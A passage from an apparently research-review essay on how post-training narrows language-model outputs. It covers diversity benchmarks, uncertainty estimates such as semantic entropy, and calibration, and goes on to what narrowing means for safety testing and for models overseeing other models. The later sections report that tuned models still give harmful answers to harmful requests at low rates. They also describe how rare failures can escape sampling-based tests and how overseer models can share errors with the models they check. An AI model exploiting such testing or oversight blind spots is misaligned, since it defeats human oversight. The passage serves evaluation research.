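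The evidence for a wider range of ideas is weaker. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were still good.

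This is compatible with the finding by Karouzos and colleagues that switching off a model's reasoning hardly changed its diversity, because the two interventions differ. An empty reasoning section leaves the request as it was, so if the weights give the river a high probability for that request, the river will still dominate. A new prompt changes the request, and the same weights can then assign very different probabilities to the answers. For example, suppose a model uses a river 80% of the time and ten other images 2% of the time each, for an effective number of 2.6. If a prompt rules out the river and leaves the other images in proportion, the effective number rises to 10. The weights that cause the narrowing also contain the alternatives, and *Verbalized Sampling* relies on this when it asks for several answers at once.

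Prompting therefore helps only people who know to ask for something unusual or whose provider adds such an instruction.

### Comparisons with human answers

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provide the kind of human baseline that the original study lacked. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a dataset where about three volunteers had answered each prompt, and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open models. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, and similar sampling settings.

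| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Davey and colleagues argue that most people hear from many others but consult the same model, so the first and third rows are the right ones to compare when judging what a user is exposed to. The second row shows that switching to another model closes about half of the gap between them. The second row is also the fairest one for comparing models and people as groups, because each answer comes from a different source.

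Length may explain part of the difference. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and longer answers tend to cover more of the same points. When Davey and colleagues cut all the answers to 500 characters, the gap between one model and different people hardly changed under two other similarity measures, one of which uses no embeddings. They did not repeat this test for the gap between different models and different people, which is smaller and could depend more on length.

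The difference between models and people was larger in languages that a model handled well, judging by its translations. In Basque, the human answers were more alike than those of different models. The models' greater variety may not benefit Basque speakers, because some of the small models wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, and incoherent text counts as variety. Of the 253 pairs of models, only eight were less similar than two people, and all eight included one of the two smallest models.

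*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) also found that 20 leading models were less varied than human writers, and that larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Each model writes ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, according to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025). *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the benchmark groups these answers with a classifier trained on 1,100 human-labelled pairs. The results date from April 2025, so they don't cover current models.

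In a more recent survey, *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," to 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. Each model answered up to eight times, and Parikh counted exact matches rather than using embeddings or classifiers. Oak made up 95% of answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. When asked to pick any word at all, models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of the total.

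People also have favourites. Parikh compared the models with published records of the examples that people give for a category, and found that the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. The models almost never gave some common human answers, such as orange and tomato. Word frequency doesn't explain the concentration. If models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in text, the top answer's share would have averaged 12%, but it was 63%. The one-word format doesn't explain it either, since oak led just as clearly when models could answer at any length.

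Parikh also scored each model by how surprising its answers were given those of all the others. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional, at 1.00 bit, meaning its answers typically had a probability of 50% among the other models' answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the most unusual, at 5.30 bits, a probability of about 2.5%. Mainstream assistants from large developers clustered at the conventional end, and models with light tuning or a special persona clustered at the unusual end.

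When models don't give the most popular answer, they often give the second most popular one. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. This may help explain why the prompts tested by Schaeffer and colleagues increased variety within each model more than differences between models, since models that avoid the same cliché may all switch to the same alternative.

Many of the 105 models are successive releases by the same few developers, so the percentages overstate how many independent systems agree. Agreement on trees and tools also doesn't show that models make the same mistakes, which matters when one model oversees another. Still, the results are strong evidence that, for simple choices, current models concentrate on default answers more than people do.

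### Different individuals or one noisy average?

A group's answers can vary because each person is inconsistent or because people hold stable views that differ. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, designed a study to distinguish these causes. They used data from an earlier experiment in which people saw a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and picked the colour they most associated with it from 88 options. Each person did this twice per word, so the researchers could compare the variation between people with the variation between one person's two answers.

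Murthy and colleagues simulated similar groups with ten open models. To create different "individuals", they raised the temperature or put a different description of a person or different random words before the question. On their measure of how far individuals differ, people scored 15.82, and no model came close. Random words increased the differences more than descriptions of people did.

The second task asked which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The questions covered animals, on which people mostly agree, and American politicians, on which they don't. A statistical model estimated how many distinct versions of each concept existed in the group. Only a few models reached the human level, and none of these had gone through preference tuning.

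These results show that raising the temperature is a poor substitute for a varied population, because it makes every simulated person less consistent without giving any of them a different point of view. The effect of tuning is less clear than the paper's title suggests. On the colour task, preference-tuned models scored about the same as or lower than their counterparts, except for some Gemma models. The gap between people and all the models, tuned or not, is the stronger finding. Murthy and colleagues still suggest that training a model to follow accepted values may reduce the diversity of thought and opinion it represents.

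Models can also closely resemble individual people while varying less than people do. *Who Owns That?* (2026) compared 108 sets of human judgements about ownership with judgements from 24 model configurations across 42 scenarios. The models agreed with each other more than people did, but a model and a person were about as similar as two people.

Averaging can explain this. If people's positions have a variance of σ² around their average, the expected squared distance between two random people is 2σ². A model that always gives the average position has an expected squared distance of only σ² from a random person, so it is typically closer to a person than another person is. Similarity to people therefore doesn't show that a model covers the range of their views.

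### Variety of answers and representation of views

The claim that narrowing reduces the range of views is about which positions a model expresses, and measures of spread do not capture that. Suppose 60% of a population holds position A, 30% holds B and 10% holds C. The table compares this population with three models. "Distance" is the share of answers that would have to change for the model to match the population.

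| Source | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 | 0% |
| Model that always answers A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 40% |
| Model that chooses evenly | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | 27% |
| Model with the shares reversed | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.90 | 50% |

The last model has exactly the right entropy, but by this measure it represents the population worst, even worse than the model that never expresses B or C. Restoring lost entropy could therefore improve or worsen representation, depending on which answers receive the extra probability.

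The same problem affects claims about base models. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models continue Reddit conversations with more variety in wording and meaning than their tuned versions, and concludes that they better capture the diversity of human speakers. This is plausible, since pretraining rewards matching the frequencies in human text. But the metrics treat more variety as better, so they can't show whether the model expresses each view about as often as Reddit users do.

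Research on models' opinions predates the Hivemind debate. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of American demographic groups, and found that the models reflected some groups much more than others. The models they tested are now several generations old. Among more recent work, Parikh cites a Center for AI Safety dashboard on which models rank options nearly identically when they have to choose between them, and a study by Wright and colleagues in which all 27 models tested conveyed less diverse knowledge than a web search.

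Neither of these newer results compares a model's opinions with a population's. The first shows that models agree with each other, which they could do at any point on the political spectrum. The second concerns information, and a web search may include views that few people hold. Together, the results make it more plausible that users encounter a narrower range of positions, but there is much less evidence on contested views than on metaphors and trees.

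A better test would be to ask a current model the same survey questions many times, in several wordings, and compare the share of its answers that take each position with the survey results for the population and for groups within it. The test would also have to count the positions mentioned inside each answer, because chat models often present both sides of a dispute, as Lake and colleagues found. The aim would be to find positions that many people hold but the model neither adopts nor mentions.

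## Tests of uncertainty estimates on narrowed models

Asking a model the same question several times can expose errors, because answers that disagree can't all be right. This check misses a mistake that the model repeats every time, so whether it still works on narrowed models depends on how often they repeat their mistakes and whether training makes them do it more.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

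Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the best-known version of the check in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). It is designed to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the correct protein variant on some runs and a similar one on others. Pretraining gives a reason to expect this, because a model that can't identify which of several answers is right predicts text better on average by spreading its probability over all of them.

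The researchers sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, had GPT-3.5 group them by meaning, and computed the semantic entropy of the groups. They then sampled one more answer at temperature 0.1 and marked it right or wrong. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic.

Each method's score is its AUROC, the chance that it assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping the answers scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698.

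All six models had gone through instruction or chat tuning, so semantic entropy still worked despite any narrowing the tuning caused. But the comparison included no base models, so we can't tell from it whether the method would have worked better before tuning. Farquhar and colleagues also state that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

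### When every sample repeats the error

Semantic entropy is zero when ten sampled answers are identical, whether they are right or wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well several methods detect such repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as it. For each of four tuned models, they compared correct answers with self-consistent errors and, separately, with errors that varied between samples.

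Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low scores mostly follow from how the researchers chose the errors. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, semantic entropy is already at its minimum, so no correct answer can have lower entropy.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger share of their errors is therefore the kind that sampling can't detect. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. At those rates, the overall score would be about 0.80 if 20% of a model's errors were self-consistent and 0.63 if 60% were, even if the model made fewer mistakes in total.

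The low temperature probably inflated the count. Suppose one token decides between a right and a wrong answer, and a model picks the wrong one 80% of the time at temperature 1. Fifteen samples will all be wrong 4% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and all fifteen will be wrong 40% of the time. The study tested only tuned models, and Tan and colleagues say the causes of self-consistent errors need further research.

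### How often do all the answers agree?

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, makes the most direct case that tuning is the cause. Liu sampled ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA and calculated the single-cluster rate, which is the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. Grouping answers by shared pairs of letters gave a rate of 40%, and grouping them by embedding similarity gave 79%.

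Liu also tried a third method on 200 of the questions, grouping answers by whether they entailed each other, as Farquhar and colleagues did. The single-cluster rate was only 6% to 9%, depending on the entailment model, compared with 28.5% for letter pairs on the same questions. Liu argues that entailment models are too strict because they separate answers that make the same point with different details. That is a real problem with long answers, but the letter-pair method can wrongly group answers with opposite meanings. "It is legal" and "it is illegal" share 9 of their 12 distinct letter pairs, an overlap of 0.75, which is above Liu's threshold of 0.4 for putting two answers in the same group.

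The embedding result isn't much more reliable. Liu checked it on 50 questions with a second embedding model and got a single-cluster rate of 92%, compared with 78% from the first. But the numbers of groups the two models found per question were almost uncorrelated (0.033). This suggests that at least one of the models can't reliably identify the questions where answers have collapsed, although Liu counts the check as independent confirmation of the high rate.

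The letter-pair rate also depends on the limit on answer length. Liu cut answers off after 40 tokens in the main test. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 100 tokens lowered the rate from 32% to 10%, and raising it to 200 lowered the rate to 8%.

Liu's other main result is that semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.500 on the single-cluster questions. This follows from the definition, since every such question scores zero and every comparison is a tie. The AUROCs over all 790 questions are more useful. They were 0.548 with letter pairs and 0.542 with embeddings, both far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported.

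Some of that gap probably arises because TruthfulQA targets learned misconceptions, which Farquhar and colleagues excluded from their claims. Marking errors may also have lowered the scores. A 3-billion-parameter model marked the answers, and on a sample it agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers 77% of the time. If its mistakes were random, and correct and incorrect answers were equally common, a method with a true AUROC of 0.69 would appear to score about 0.60.

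Liu advises practitioners to distrust sampling-based estimates whenever the single-cluster rate exceeds 5%. But a model that knows every answer in a test would have a rate of 100%, so a high rate may only mean that the questions were easy. A high rate among wrong answers is the warning sign, and measuring it requires an answer key.

### The effect of tuning on the single-cluster rate

To isolate the effect of tuning, Liu compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B on the 200 questions, using letter pairs. The single-cluster rate rose from 1.0% to 28.5%, and the average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. The instruct model's answers were therefore much less varied, but Liu does not report how well semantic entropy found errors in the base model, so the comparison does not show how tuning affected error detection.

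Semantic entropy may not have identified the base model's wrong answers well. Its average for that model was 2.158 nats, close to the maximum of 2.303 for ten samples. If nearly every question scores close to the maximum, the score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better than if nearly every question scores zero. Moderate narrowing could make semantic entropy more useful by removing differences in wording that the grouping method mistakes for differences in meaning.

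Liu also compared training stages in two families of open models. Zephyr comes from the base model Mistral-7B, and Tülu 3 comes from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Single-cluster rate | Average groups, out of 10 | Semantic entropy (nats) | Token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 2.170 | 1.175 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 2.024 | 1.055 |
| After DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 | 1.897 | 0.776 |
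| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 | 2.209 | – |
| After SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 | 2.123 | – |
| After DPO and RLVR (Tülu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 | 2.174 | – |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not. But with 200 questions, the rise in Zephyr's single-cluster rate from 1.5% to 4.0% amounts to five questions. SFT and DPO each reduced the average number of groups by about 0.6. In Tülu 3, the final stages increased the number of groups, and the difference between the base and final models was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Its single-cluster rate ended at 0.5%, or one question.

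The paper also argues that DPO collapses the variety of answers while preserving much of the token entropy, which would explain why token entropy still works when sampling fails. But Zephyr's final model kept more of the base model's semantic entropy (87%) than of its token entropy (66%). These figures do not support the paper's claim, although the semantic figure may understate the narrowing because ten samples can't register differences above the maximum entropy they can measure.

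The study is a preprint by a single researcher, who ran compressed versions of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It shows that some tuned models repeat themselves much more than others. Under the letter-pair method, the rate was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and 1.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Liu reasonably recommends measuring each model separately. In a later test with Mistral-7B-Instruct and a limit of 200 tokens, semantic entropy with entailment grouping scored 0.639, higher than any method in the main comparison. That test used a different model and longer answers, so it doesn't show which change raised the score.

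### Calibration before and after tuning

Semantic entropy only has to rank answers by how doubtful they are. Calibration is stricter, because answers given with 70% confidence must be right 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report drew attention to the loss of calibration after post-training, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

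Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) report broader and more recent measurements in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They measured a model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, and its accuracy as how often that group was right. They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

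Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did as well as large ones. Instruct models were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the one trained with SFT and DPO was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated. These models belong to the Zephyr family, for which Liu found that all answers fell into one group on only 4% of questions. The two studies used different questions and checkpoints, but they suggest that a model can lose calibration long before all its answers agree.

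Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each stage optimises. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the answer's probability to 60% would reduce the average loss by about 0.02 nats per question, so further pretraining should make this correction. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. Their claim that pretraining finds these adjustments whenever they are easy to learn has only partial proofs and experimental support.

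Rewarding correct answers pushes a model towards giving its best guess every time, whether that guess has a 60% or a 99% chance of being right. If answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance, a model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is calibrated and gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always answers A gets 0.6.

How much narrowing hurts error detection depends on how far it goes. If training squares the odds of each favourite answer, a confidence of 60% becomes 69% and one of 90% becomes 99%. The model becomes overconfident, but its confidence still ranks the questions in the same order, so the AUROC in principle doesn't change. If training pushes both confidences to nearly 100%, a practical number of samples is too small to distinguish them.

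Models can also be underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others. Their theory ties calibration to whether a model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer, and a model that reasons first usually can't. To test this, they trained small add-ons to make that prediction for several Qwen2.5 models. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

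Other recent papers also find that post-training harms calibration, but they differ on which stage is responsible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research that attributes the harm to instruction tuning and synthetic data. The paper itself argues that tuned models are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers, and it proposes a fix that needs no retraining. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that RLVR worsens overconfidence on mathematics.

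The damage may be reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, on the same data with SFT, GRPO or DPO. SFT restored well-calibrated confidence, but the training data covered all seven benchmark tasks, so the result doesn't show that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar ones. The choice of training examples affected accuracy. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's original solutions cut it from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

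None of these results shows that narrowing itself causes the loss of calibration, because reward training could cause both. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports no known earlier work on how lexical or token-level diversity relates to calibration or to the confidence that models state in words.

### Signals that do not need disagreement

Several methods can still detect some errors when all the samples agree. Token entropy requires the least computation, because it needs only one answer and the model's token probabilities for it. On Liu's single-cluster questions it had an AUROC of 0.603, so it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 60% of the time. On GSM8K its AUROC was 0.724. If the model answered only the half of the problems with the lowest entropy, its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%. But choosing the half with the shortest answers raised accuracy to 96.0%,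 and adding entropy to length barely improved error detection.

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) use the raw scores a network computes before the softmax. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax discards the overall level of the scores. They argue that this level reflects how much relevant training the model has had, and that higher scores indicate more reliable answers. Their method samples and groups answers as semantic entropy does, but then averages the raw scores of the chosen tokens within a group.

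Ma and colleagues tested Semantic Energy on Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B with English and Chinese questions. When all the answers to a question had the same meaning, Semantic Energy scored 0.589 to 0.667, while semantic entropy scores 0.5 by definition. Over all questions, it scored 0.748 to 0.810, compared with 0.696 to 0.774 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy therefore still detected many errors in models released in 2025, although they report that close to half of the unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets.

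Methods based on token scores can rank unanimous questions differently, although Liu argues that they must all rank them identically. Two predictions can give the chosen token the same probability but have different entropies, depending on how they divide the remaining probability among the other tokens. Semantic Energy also uses information that probabilities don't contain.

A third approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. The table compares the methods on unanimous errors.

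| Method | What it needs | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several answers | 0.36–0.54 | Tan and colleagues |
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | Tan and colleagues |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | Probability of "true" | 0.53–0.75 | Tan and colleagues |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | 0.60 | Liu |
| Semantic Energy | Several answers and raw scores | 0.59–0.67 | Ma and colleagues |
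| Probe | Internal activity and marked examples | 0.69–0.86 | Tan and colleagues |
| Probes on two models | The same, from both models | 0.79–0.93 | Tan and colleagues |

The rows from different studies are not strictly comparable. Liu and Ma's team compared unanimous errors with unanimous correct answers, while Tan's team didn't require the correct answers to be unanimous. The models and questions also differed. Within Tan's study, however, probes clearly beat the methods that need no training.

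Probes depend on having suitable training examples. Tan and colleagues found that probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the kind of questions they were trained on, but 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues' trained classifier also got worse when the questions changed. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where there may be no examples of the most important errors.

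Adding a second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. In the two-model method, the second model reads the first model's answer, and a second probe checks the second model's activity for signs of error.

Much of the gain may come from the second model being more capable. In one test on science questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 0.825 and a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874. Combining the two raised the score only to 0.879. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the second model, the combined score was 0.845. This smaller gain suggests that a weaker model can also help, but a developer checking its most capable model has no stronger one to use.

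Access also limits which uncertainty estimates a tester can use. Developers can read the raw scores and internal activity of their own models, and anyone can do so for open models. An outside tester of a closed model usually has only its answers, and sometimes token probabilities. Repeated sampling is one of the few methods available to that tester, who therefore has the hardest time working around its blind spot.

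## Consequences for behavioural testing and for models that oversee models

Safety testers also sample answers repeatedly, but to find rare harmful answers rather than disagreement. Narrowing can make harmful answers rarer, which is usually what developers want, but it can also make them too rare for a test to find. Testers often have another model grade the answers, and it may miss mistakes that it would also make.

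### What a clean test can rule out

If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time, 16 samples will include one only 15% of the time. A tester who sees none can calculate which rates remain plausible. For *n* clean samples, the 95% upper bound *u* is the rate at which a clean result would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05

For 16 samples, *u* is 17%. For large *n*, it is close to 3/*n*, so the bound is about 1% for 300 clean samples and about 0.03% for 10,000.

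If training squares the odds of a harmful answer, a rate of 1% falls to about 0.01%, which still means about 100 cases in a million uses. This is only an illustration, since real training may remove the behaviour altogether, or make it more common if the reward favours it. The result also depends on how many texts express the behaviour. If the 1% is spread evenly over 100 texts and the refusal is always worded the same way, squaring each text's probability cuts the total to about 0.0001%.

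The sharpened model is safer, but its developer is less likely to find the behaviour and remove it before release. A test with 300 samples had a 95% chance of exposing the original behaviour, but it has only a 3% chance of exposing the rarer version.

Narrowing also changes how testers should divide their samples between prompts, because the more a model repeats itself, the more they gain from trying new prompts instead of resampling old ones. For example, a narrow model might always give a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and never to the rest, while a varied model gives one 1% of the time on every prompt. If testers take sixteen samples from each of ten prompts, the varied model has an 80% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, but the narrow model has only a 10% chance. If they take one sample from each of 160 prompts, the chance is 80% for both.

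### How often refusals change

Real tuned models are not completely consistent. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures from 0 to 1, and a language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Counting partial help as a refusal reduced the average share of requests whose label changed from 25% to 11%.

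The judge caused some of these changes. At temperature 0, where answers should hardly vary, the label on Qwen2.5-7B's answers still changed for 81 requests, and for at least nine of them the judge gave different labels to identical texts.

In 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs, at least one of the 20 answers gave full help. Larsen estimates that an attacker would typically need only two attempts in these cases, so an ordinary test would find the behaviour in most of them. However, 20 samples would usually miss a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers.

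More consistent refusals would make such attacks harder. Consistency also makes it easier to pass a fixed safety standard. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 samples with no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01% will pass that test 97% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.5% will pass only 22% of the time, although both rates are below 1%.

However, a model that always helps with harmful requests is also perfectly consistent. Among Larsen's four models, Gemma 3 12B was the most consistent but refused least often (78.5%), while Qwen3 8B refused most often (92.5%) but was one of the two least consistent.

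Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, because three samples usually give the same majority label as all 20. This is a weak safety standard because a model that helps one time in five still counts as refusing. Even if all three samples are refusals, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which the model helps is 63%. The study didn't compare training stages, so it doesn't show whether tuning made refusals more consistent.

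### Harmful answers in 10,000 samples

Much larger samples reveal behaviour that Larsen's test could not. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five tuned models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their refusals. For each request, they generated one answer by always picking the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

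| Model | One answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Tuning had therefore not removed harmful answers from these models, and a test with one answer per request would have missed most of the affected requests. But the right-hand column is very sensitive to errors by the model that judged the answers. If this judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful one. Olmo's low figure rules out an error rate that high on Olmo's answers, but the judge may make more mistakes on other models' text. The study also included no base models for comparison.

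To avoid drawing 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by

p_original(answer) / p_altered(answer)

If the altered model gives some harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.001. Averaging these values over all sampled answers, with harmless ones counted as zero, estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy, but it requires access to the model's weights. It can also underestimate the rate if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would.

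A low rate for one wording doesn't guarantee a low rate for another. Phi-4's estimated rate for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was below one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. This supports using much of a test's budget for new prompts, even for models whose answers still vary.

### Forecasting failures beyond the test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimates each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. A deployment has many more queries than a test, so its worst query will probably be worse. The method converts each probability to a score,

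ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assumes that the score exceeded by only one query in *n* follows a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

It fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger *n*. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies *x* by the same factor, where 10^−x is the probability of the worst query. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The factor is then two-thirds, so the forecast is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

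The main experiment used queries that asked for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For the average error to reach 1.7 orders of magnitude, the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

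These tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled real answers and searched them for a keyword, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten is a small number of scores and that forecasts can change with the choice of test queries. Their deployments were simulated and at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They also drew both sets of queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model.

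A developer who can read token probabilities can detect a one-in-a-million sentence without sampling it, so narrowing does not necessarily hide it. A tester who can only sample may need more samples to find rare behaviour. For substances where fewer than ten queries produced any useful instructions, Jones and colleagues had to increase the number of samples from 100 to 500. The claim that narrowing hides rare behaviour is therefore strongest for outside testers.

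These testers could instead search over prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with randomly generated prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, create variations whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of the first two steps and 30% pass the last, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method takes one fixed answer per prompt, so it would work even on a model whose answer to a given prompt never varies. But the prompts are strings of tokens rather than realistic requests, and the study looked only for overlong and repetitive answers. Its estimates can be used to compare models on the same artificial prompts, but not to predict how often users will see a failure.

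Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in realistic conversations, also loses precision for very rare behaviour. A developer's report of zero harmful answers is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of prompts, the samples per prompt, the temperature and the upper bound. None of these studies surveys developers' 2026 system cards, safety frameworks or safety cases to see whether they give these details or measure output diversity, so the studies don't show how often developers account for narrowing.

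### Why narrow models need not share errors

Two narrow models can still disagree, so low diversity within each one doesn't prove that an overseer shares the errors of the model it checks. Suppose the error in a numerical answer is the sum of three independent parts: one common to all models on that question, one specific to the model, and one that varies randomly between samples, with variances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Two answers from the same model share the first two parts, so their errors have a correlation of 0.7. Two answers from different models share only the first, so their errors have a correlation of 0.4. If training removes the random part, the correlation within a model rises to 1 and the correlation between models rises to 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, although neither model's average error has changed. If the models had no error in common, the correlation between them would stay at zero however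 narrow they became.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. Across four datasets, errors had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), panels of different models solved 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more of the AIME 2024 problems than panels that sampled one model repeatedly, even though individual answers were equally accurate in both. Using different models therefore removes some of the shared error but often leaves much of it.

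Narrowing can help or hurt oversight, depending on the question. Suppose an overseer accepts any answer that matches its own. If the overseer and the model it oversees each give a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, independently of each other, the overseer accepts that answer on 36% of attempts. If narrowing makes both models always give that answer, the overseer always accepts it. If both models instead start at 40% and narrowing removes the wrong answer, the rate at which the overseer accepts it falls from 16% to zero.

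### Measuring shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduce a similarity measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. On multiple-choice questions, it first computes how often two models would agree if each picked an option according to its probabilities:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ_o p_1(o) · p_2(o)

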